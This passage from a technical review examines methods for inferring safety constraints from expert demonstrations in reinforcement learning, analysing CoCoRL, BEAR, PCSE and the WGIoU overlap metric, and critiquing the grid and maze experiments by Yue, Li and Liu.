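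Lindner and colleagues also prove that this is the largest set of policies the learner can guarantee safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside this set, some constraint forbids the policy while leaving every demonstrator optimal for some reward.

If the learner knows that the constraint is hard, it can explore a little further by switching between demonstrated routes. Suppose two such routes cross, and one uses its whole budget before the junction and the other after it. An agent that switches from the first to the second there uses twice the budget. Under a hard constraint, both routes have zero cost, so switching is safe.

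The drawback is that the agent learns little that is new. If the features are visits to individual state-action pairs, the agent only takes actions that some demonstrator took, so it never finds out whether the bridge holds. More varied demonstrations help. Kim and colleagues used demonstrations of several tasks to loosen constraints that would otherwise have forbidden too much.

The number of demonstrations needed can be large. Lindner and colleagues give a bound that depends on the number of corner points of the true safe set. If the demonstrators are optimal and rewards are linear in the features, about 1,060 demonstrated policies are enough for a 95% chance of losing no reward when the set has 10 corner points, and about 15,200 are enough when it has 100.

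The learner must also estimate each policy's feature totals from sample trajectories, so the guarantee allows a small excess over the budget. With 10 features, 20 demonstrated policies, one constraint and γ = 0.9, the paper's formula requires about 30,000 trajectories per policy to keep the excess below 0.1 with 95% probability.

In practice, CoCoRL needed far fewer demonstrations. About 200 were enough for good driving at a simulated road junction, and the policies it returned remained safe when the other drivers became much more aggressive. Sometimes the optimiser found no policy within the safe set, so the car used a default controller that stopped before the junction. Lindner and colleagues say the optimiser probably failed because it relies on random exploration to find a first acceptable policy. That exploration took place in a simulator, and the safety guarantee covers only the resulting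 policy.

Under a soft constraint, mixing policies also lets the agent explore freely in some episodes. Suppose the budget is 0.5, the largest possible total cost is 10, and the agent knows that some policy, such as standing still, has zero cost. If it explores freely in 5% of episodes and stands still in the rest, its expected cost stays within the budget. Exploring this way takes 20 times as many episodes, and a single exploratory episode may cost far more than 0.5. Under a hard constraint, the agent cannot use any such exploratory episodes.

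### Acting only where every plausible model is safe

In a more active approach from research on safe control, the agent gradually extends the region where it knows it can act safely. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for robots with unknown dynamics. The agent keeps a set of all the dynamics models consistent with its data. It follows a plan only if, under every model in the set, the plan respects the constraints and ends in a region known to be safe. Among such plans, it chooses one that would reach an informative state under at least one of the models.

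The agent either reaches the informative state and collects data there, or ends up somewhere else and learns from the discrepancy that the model behind its plan was wrong. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the agent learns the dynamics to within a chosen tolerance in finite time and, with high probability, never breaks a constraint. It also doesn't need anyone to return it to the start between attempts. They tested the method on simulated car racing and drone flight.

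The guarantee holds only if the constraints are known. The drone knows where the obstacles are, but not how air currents will affect it. The guarantee also requires a safe region to start from, dynamics that are smooth to a known degree, and bounded noise. Even then, the method can discover only safe behaviour that can be reached by gradually changing behaviour already known to be safe. Prajapat and colleagues describe an earlier method for uncertain constraints, but it requires exact knowledge of the dynamics. An ICRL learner knows neither the constraints nor the dynamics.

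A learner that applies the same caution to rules acts only if every plausible combination of dynamics and constraint allows it. Under a hard constraint, learning more about the dynamics then never adds an untried action to the safe set. If an action the expert never takes would earn more than the expert's choice, it is forbidden. Otherwise, there is no evidence about whether it is allowed. The learner can extend the safe set only by asking the expert about new states that it reaches safely, for example when a random move takes it off the usual path.

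*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows constraint violations during training in a simulator but not afterwards. The agent trains on many related tasks and learns a collection of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for almost any task it might meet. It also learns a single cautious policy that is safe in all of them. When it faces a new task in the real world, it starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in more rewarding ones. With high probability, every policy it runs there satisfies the constraint.

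The cautious policy has to satisfy the constraint with some margin in every possible task, because that margin makes the mixing safe. As in the example with 5% exploration, the constraint limits expected cost, so individual episodes may still exceed the limit. The number of real-world samples needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with a measure of how varied the tasks are. This measure can be much smaller than the number of states and actions. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound.

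Their agent doesn't need to know the constraint in advance, but it observes the constraint's value at every step, both in the simulator and in the real world. An ICRL learner doesn't observe this value. An engineer could first infer a cost function in the simulator and use that instead, but the real-world guarantee would then hold only for the inferred constraint. If the learner had failed to infer that the lion was dangerous, the agent could walk into it without violating that constraint.

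### When a guarantee without a limit on violations is enough

BEAR and PCSE are acceptable where violations do little harm and can be reversed. A cleaning robot that has to learn to stay off a rug can cross it 800 times without much harm. Both strategies are unsuitable where one violation could injure someone. They are also unsuitable where a violation, such as a car crash, ends the experiment, because the sample-complexity results assume that the learner can return to a forbidden pair as often as it needs to.

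A simulator removes the danger but often makes BEAR unnecessary. If engineers can set the simulator to any state, they can sample every pair equally often, and the preprint's bound for uniform sampling is of the same order as its bound for BEAR. These algorithms are therefore most useful where violations are harmless but the learner still has to travel to each state, such as in a simulator that only runs forward from a fixed start or on a physical test track with foam obstacles. The robots and self-driving cars that Yue and colleagues give as motivation fit this description during testing, but not in ordinary use.

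## Checking the recovered constraint: experiments and measures

After exploring, the learner returns a cost function that must be checked. Yue, Li and Liu train a new policy under the recovered constraint, measure its reward and cost, and compare the recovered constraint directly with the true one. Measuring the cost and comparing the constraints both require a test environment whose designer knows the true rule, so an engineer with a real task can usually measure only the reward.

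### Reward and cost of the learned policy

The learned policy should earn as much discounted reward as the expert, and earning more suggests that it violates the true constraint. Suppose a grid has seven by seven cells, with the goal in the corner opposite the start, eight possible moves and γ = 0.7. The diagonal path takes six moves and earns $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$. If a forbidden cell on the diagonal forces the expert to take seven moves, the expert earns 0.118. A learned policy that earns 0.168 must go through the forbidden cell. One that earns 0.082 takes eight moves, probably because it learned a constraint that doesn't exist. If the expert is optimal, this check works even when the true constraint is unknown.

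The policy's discounted cost under the true constraint should match the expert's, which need not be zero. If 5% of moves go in one of eight random directions, every step beside a forbidden cell has a 0.6% chance of slipping into it. Discounting can also hide late violations. With γ = 0.7 and a cost of 1, entering the cell on the fourth step adds 0.34, but entering it on the twentieth adds 0.001. A plain count of violations avoids this problem.

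### The overlap score

The third measure is the Weighted Generalized Intersection over Union (WGIoU), which Yue, Li and Liu devised for this purpose. It adapts a score from object detection that divides the area two regions share by the area they cover together. WGIoU also accounts for the size of the costs.

The first step is to divide both cost functions by the smallest positive cost that occurs in either of them. Every cost is then either zero or at least 1. Writing $\hat c^*$ and $c^*$ for the rescaled learned and true costs, the score is

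$$\text{WGIoU}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sum \hat c^*c^*}{\sum \max\{\hat c^*,\;c^*,\;\hat c^*c^*\}} & \text{if the two overlap,}\\[2.5ex] \exp\!\big(-\sum\max\{\hat c^*,\,c^*\}\big)-1 & \text{if they do not,}\end{cases}$$

where the sums run over all state-action pairs. The preprint prints the last term in the first denominator as the sum of all the products. It has to be the product for each pair separately, because otherwise a perfect match on a map of 49 items would score 1/49 instead of 1.

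Where both costs are positive, their product is at least as large as either of them, so it is the maximum. Where only one is positive, the product is zero and the maximum is that cost. The first line therefore equals

$$\frac{\text{matched}}{\text{matched}+\text{missed}+\text{false}},$$

where "matched" is the sum of the products, "missed" is the true cost that the learner left out, and "false" is the cost that it put in the wrong place.

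Suppose that three cells are forbidden, each with a true cost of 1, and count each cell as one item.

| What the learner returns | Missed cells | False cells | WGIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cells, cost 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two of the cells, cost 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two of the cells, cost 15 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Two of the cells and a wrong one, all cost 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two of the cells, cost 1, and a wrong one, cost 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.9995 |
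| Nothing | 3 | 0 | −0.95 |
| One wrong cell, cost 1 | 3 | 1 | −0.98 |

The third row has the same missing cell as the second but a much higher score. Under a hard constraint, costs of 1 and 15 forbid a cell equally well, so this difference in score doesn't reflect how well the constraint was recovered. Missed cells hardly affect the score when the learned costs are much larger than the true ones, and false cells hardly affect it when the learned costs are much smaller. Cost differences of this size do occur in grids of the same design, where the colour scales on the maps of learned costs by Yue, Wang and colleagues run to roughly 15, 6, 12.5 and 2.5, although the true cost was 1 everywhere.

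The fifth row is worse, because adding a mistake to the second row's answer raises the score from 0.67 to almost 1. The tiny false cost becomes the unit for rescaling, so each correct cell counts as $1{,}000\times1{,}000$, while the missed cell counts as only 1,000. A learner working from estimates could easily produce such a tiny cost.

A negative score is not very informative because it depends on the total cost but not on where the cost is. Forbidding a cell next to the right one scores the same as forbidding one at the other end of the grid. The generalized IoU used in object detection accounts for distance, but WGIoU leaves that part out.

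The score also depends on whether the program counts cells or moves. As calculated earlier, only one of the eight moves into a central cell may earn more than the expert's choice. A learner that correctly forbids only that move would score 1 if the program counted cells and 1/8 if it counted moves. It would be clearer to set every positive cost to 1, state whether the score counts cells or moves, and list missed and false ones separately.

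### The grid experiments

In their preprint, Yue, Li and Liu tested six exploration strategies in four 7×7 grids, each with different forbidden cells. The agent starts in the lower left corner. The goal is in the upper left corner in the third grid and in the upper right corner in the others. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and entering a forbidden cell has a cost of 1. At each step the agent chooses among eight moves, but with probability 0.05 the move fails and the agent goes in a random direction. An episode lasts at most 50 steps. The expert is a policy trained under the true constraint.

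The experiments tested BEAR, PCSE and the four general-purpose rules described earlier. The ε-greedy rule took a random action with probability $1/\sqrt{k}$ in round $k$, so the probability falls to 10% by round 100. Every strategy ran for one episode per round, with five random seeds. The whole study ran on a desktop computer.

PCSE needed the fewest samples, and all six strategies ended with similar performance. The preprint presents the results as learning curves, with no table of the samples each strategy needed and no number for how many PCSE saved. The text doesn't rank the other five strategies, so it doesn't say whether BEAR, which has a sample-complexity theorem, beat random exploration, which has none.

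Yue, Li and Liu write in the introduction that PCSE "significantly outperforms" the other strategies, but they report no significance test. The bands around their curves are 68% confidence intervals. With five seeds, a band of one standard error on each side misses the true mean more than a third of the time. If the bands of two strategies just touch, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Counting the samples each seed needs to reach the expert's reward and cost would provide stronger evidence.

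Running one episode per round also suits BEAR and PCSE, which waste samples when rounds are long. The result therefore doesn't show how they would do if planning took a lot of computation and the learner could replan only occasionally. With equally short rounds, the choice of strategy hardly mattered in the small-grid test of AceIRL described earlier. PCSE's filters might explain why it did better, but showing this would require an experiment that switches them off one at a time.

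The published version compares PCSE with at least one more baseline than the preprint does. Yue, Li and Liu write on their 2025 poster that PCSE outperforms "six other baselines", whereas the preprint used five. The poster's text doesn't name the baselines or give any values, and in the published abstract they write only that the algorithms were validated "across various environments". If the added baseline is another general-purpose rule, beating it adds little. Beating uniform sampling from a generative model would be a much stronger result, because that method can collect data from any state without having to reach it first.

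### Harmless omissions and real failures

In the second and fourth grids, the overlap score levelled off below 1. Yue, Li and Liu attribute this to minimality, since the forbidden cells the learner left out offered no gain in reward.

For example, suppose the goal is in the upper right corner and the forbidden cells are the centre and the lower right corner. The centre lies on the shortest route, but entering the lower right corner never brings the agent closer to the goal. A perfect learner finds only the centre, however much it explores, and scores 0.5 if its costs match the true ones.

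A low score could equally mean that the learner failed to find a rule it should have found. A tester can distinguish the two cases by using the true transition probabilities and the expert's exact policy to work out which forbidden cells the expert's behaviour reveals, then scoring the learner against those cells alone. In the example, the learner that finds the centre would score 1, and one that finds only the corner would score below 0. Yue, Li and Liu support their explanation with maps of the learned constraints, but report no such score.

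A second test compares the learned policy's reward and cost with the expert's. If both match, the missing cells made no difference to this policy. If both are higher than the expert's, the learner missed a rule that mattered. If only the cost is higher, that suggests a tie, where the policy happened to take a forbidden route no shorter than the expert's.

Equally short routes are common with eight moves. In the third grid, where the goal is directly above the start, there would be 51 shortest routes if no cells were forbidden and moves never failed. Whether the policy enters a missed cell can therefore depend on how the program breaks ties, and a run may have zero cost only by chance. A tester who knows the true constraint can find the highest cost among all policies that earn the best reward under the learned constraint. If that cost is no higher than the expert's, the omission is harmless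 in this task.

An error in the recovered constraint that is harmless in one environment may still be harmful in another, as with the slow path once a landslide had closed the expert's route. *ILCL* (2025), a paper on learning constraints on the order and timing of events, describes a suitable test. For the first of its three tasks, it takes the constraints learned with 10 random seeds, transfers them to 10 new, randomly generated environments and trains a constrained policy in each. It then records a thousand trajectories with varying starts or goals. The grid experiments with BEAR and PCSE tested each constraint only in the grid where the learner had inferred it.

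### The point maze and approximate visit counts

Yue, Li and Liu also ran PCSE in a continuous environment, a simulated maze of five metres by five in which one cell of one square metre is forbidden. The agent is a ball that can be pushed in eight directions. Its state consists of two numbers for position and two for velocity. It earns a reward of 1 for coming within half a metre of the goal. Episodes last at most 500 steps, and random noise affects the observed positions.

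A continuous state practically never repeats, so counting visits exactly would give 0 or 1 everywhere. Yue, Li and Liu replace the count with a pseudo-count based on a density model, which estimates how likely each state is from the states seen so far. After $n$ observations, the pseudo-count of a state $x$ is

$$\hat N_n(x)=n\,\rho_n(x),$$

where $\rho_n(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $x$. If the model gives a small region a probability of 0.02 after 1,000 observations, the region has a pseudo-count of 20, and the learner computes its error bound as if it had been there 20 times.

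A density model's weakness is that it fills gaps by smoothing. A spot just behind a thin wall can get a high pseudo-count because the ball has often passed on the other side. The learner would then treat the spot as well explored, although the ball has never been there.

The preprint also defines $\rho'_n(x)$, the probability that the model would give to $x$ after seeing it once more, but its formula for the pseudo-count doesn't use this quantity. It would help to detect the problem. If the probabilities behaved like real proportions, $\hat N$ visits out of a total of $m$, one more visit would change $\hat N/m$ into $(\hat N+1)/(m+1)$. Solving for $\hat N$ gives

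$$\hat N=\frac{\rho_n(1-\rho'_n)}{\rho'_n-\rho_n}.$$

If another visit raises the probability from 0.020 to 0.021, this gives about 20, which matches the simple formula. If it raises the probability to 0.030, the result is about 2. Such a large change from one visit suggests that the original 0.02 came mostly from neighbouring states.

The maze results are a map of the inferred constraint and curves of reward and cost. The text gives no ranking of strategies or overlap score. The experiment shows that PCSE can run with continuous states, but is weak evidence that PCSE explores them efficiently. The theorems don't cover this case, since they assume a finite number of states.

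An overlap score would be hard to interpret here anyway. As *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* concludes, the inferred constraint covers all the states from which failure is inevitable. A ball that moves at one metre per second and can brake at two metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop, so at that speed a correct constraint would include a 25-centimetre strip in front of the forbidden cell. Its overlap with the one-metre cell alone would be only $1/1.25=0.8$. A ball at rest in the same strip would be safe, so we can't tell from a map of positions alone whether the constraint is right.

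### How the runs compare with the theory

The experimental sections of the preprint don't report γ, δ or σ, the constant that converts visits into an error bound. Yue, Wang and colleagues, in a paper with the same first author and grid design, list γ = 0.7 and a "stopping threshold" of 0.001, but no δ or σ. Their linked code is the place to look for the constants they used. The BEAR and PCSE experiments may have used other values.

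The theory requires fewer samples with γ = 0.7 than in the earlier calculation with γ = 0.9. If the expert needs seven moves, wasting one at the start lowers the return from 0.118 to 0.082, so the smallest reward advantage is at most 0.035. With this value, a maximum reward and cost of 1, and δ = 0.05, σ is about 820. Each pair then needs about 15 million visits before its error bound falls below the trivial value of 1.

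A run of 10,000 rounds, with one 50-step episode per round, would provide only about 1,300 visits per pair on average, less than a ten-thousandth of the required number. The experiments by Yue, Wang and colleagues used uniform sampling and three seeds. Their curves cover only 25 to 50 rounds, and the learned policies had reached the expert's reward by the end.

The threshold of 0.001 can't be the theorem's accuracy ε unless the program used a far smaller σ. With σ at 820, reaching that accuracy would take about $3\times10^{14}$ visits per pair, which would take more than 3,000 years at a million steps per second. The threshold may belong to another part of the program, such as the planner.

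So the runs support exploring where data are scarce, but they don't test the guarantee. As noted earlier, the learner could not have used the error bounds to rank routes with the theorem's σ, so PCSE's lead probably depends on a smaller σ. Testers should repeat the comparison with several values of σ to see whether the lead persists.

### Untested conditions and later work

In their summary for a general audience, Yue, Li and Liu write that both strategies "work well in real-world-like test scenarios". That description is generous, since the tests used grids of 49 cells and one simulated maze. Larger tests are available. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers virtual and realistic benchmarks, and 14 of the 18 methods in their table handle continuous states or actions.

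The expert in the grids was trained under the true constraint, and the learner knew the exact reward. Neither is likely in practice. To test the first assumption, a tester could make the expert take a wrong action in, say, 1%, 5% and 10% of its answers, and record when the learner starts to permit forbidden cells. To test the second, the tester could give the learner a slightly wrong reward, for example by leaving out a small penalty for rough ground, and count the false rules that result. Yue, Wang and colleagues also leave real-world tasks, including robotics, to future work.

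No independent replication of the BEAR and PCSE experiments appears to have been published. The closest study, by Yue, Wang and colleagues, tested neither algorithm, but its results support the underlying method because the recovered cost functions led to safe policies in similar grids.

Later comparisons have addressed other questions. *ILCL* compares its method with an earlier ICRL algorithm, a method for transferable constraints and several imitation methods. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE; both are offline methods, and neither explores. Comparing PCSE with either of them, on the same task and with the same number of expert answers, would show whether the benefit of its exploration justifies the extra effort.

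### Warning signs in practice

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The learned policy earns more than the expert | The learner missed a rule, or the expert was not optimal | Find the first state where the two behave differently and ask the expert whether the learned action is allowed |
| The learned policy earns less than the expert | A false rule, or a planning error | Under a hard constraint, look for positive costs on actions that the expert takes |
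| The overlap score jumps although the map of forbidden cells barely changes | Very large or very small costs | Set all positive costs to 1 and count missed and false cells |
| Different random seeds produce different rules | Reward advantages too close to zero for the amount of data | List each estimated advantage with its margin of error, and collect more data on the uncertain ones |
| The constraint has been tested only where the learner inferred it | Omitted rules that would matter elsewhere | Change the start, goal and layout, train new policies and count violations |
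| The learner is confident about places it never reached | Smoothing in the density model | Measure the distance from each such place to the nearest recorded visit |
| The run meets its stopping rule after a few visits per pair | A hand-tuned σ | Recompute the bound with the theorem's σ, and don't quote δ as a guarantee if the bound is still at its cap |
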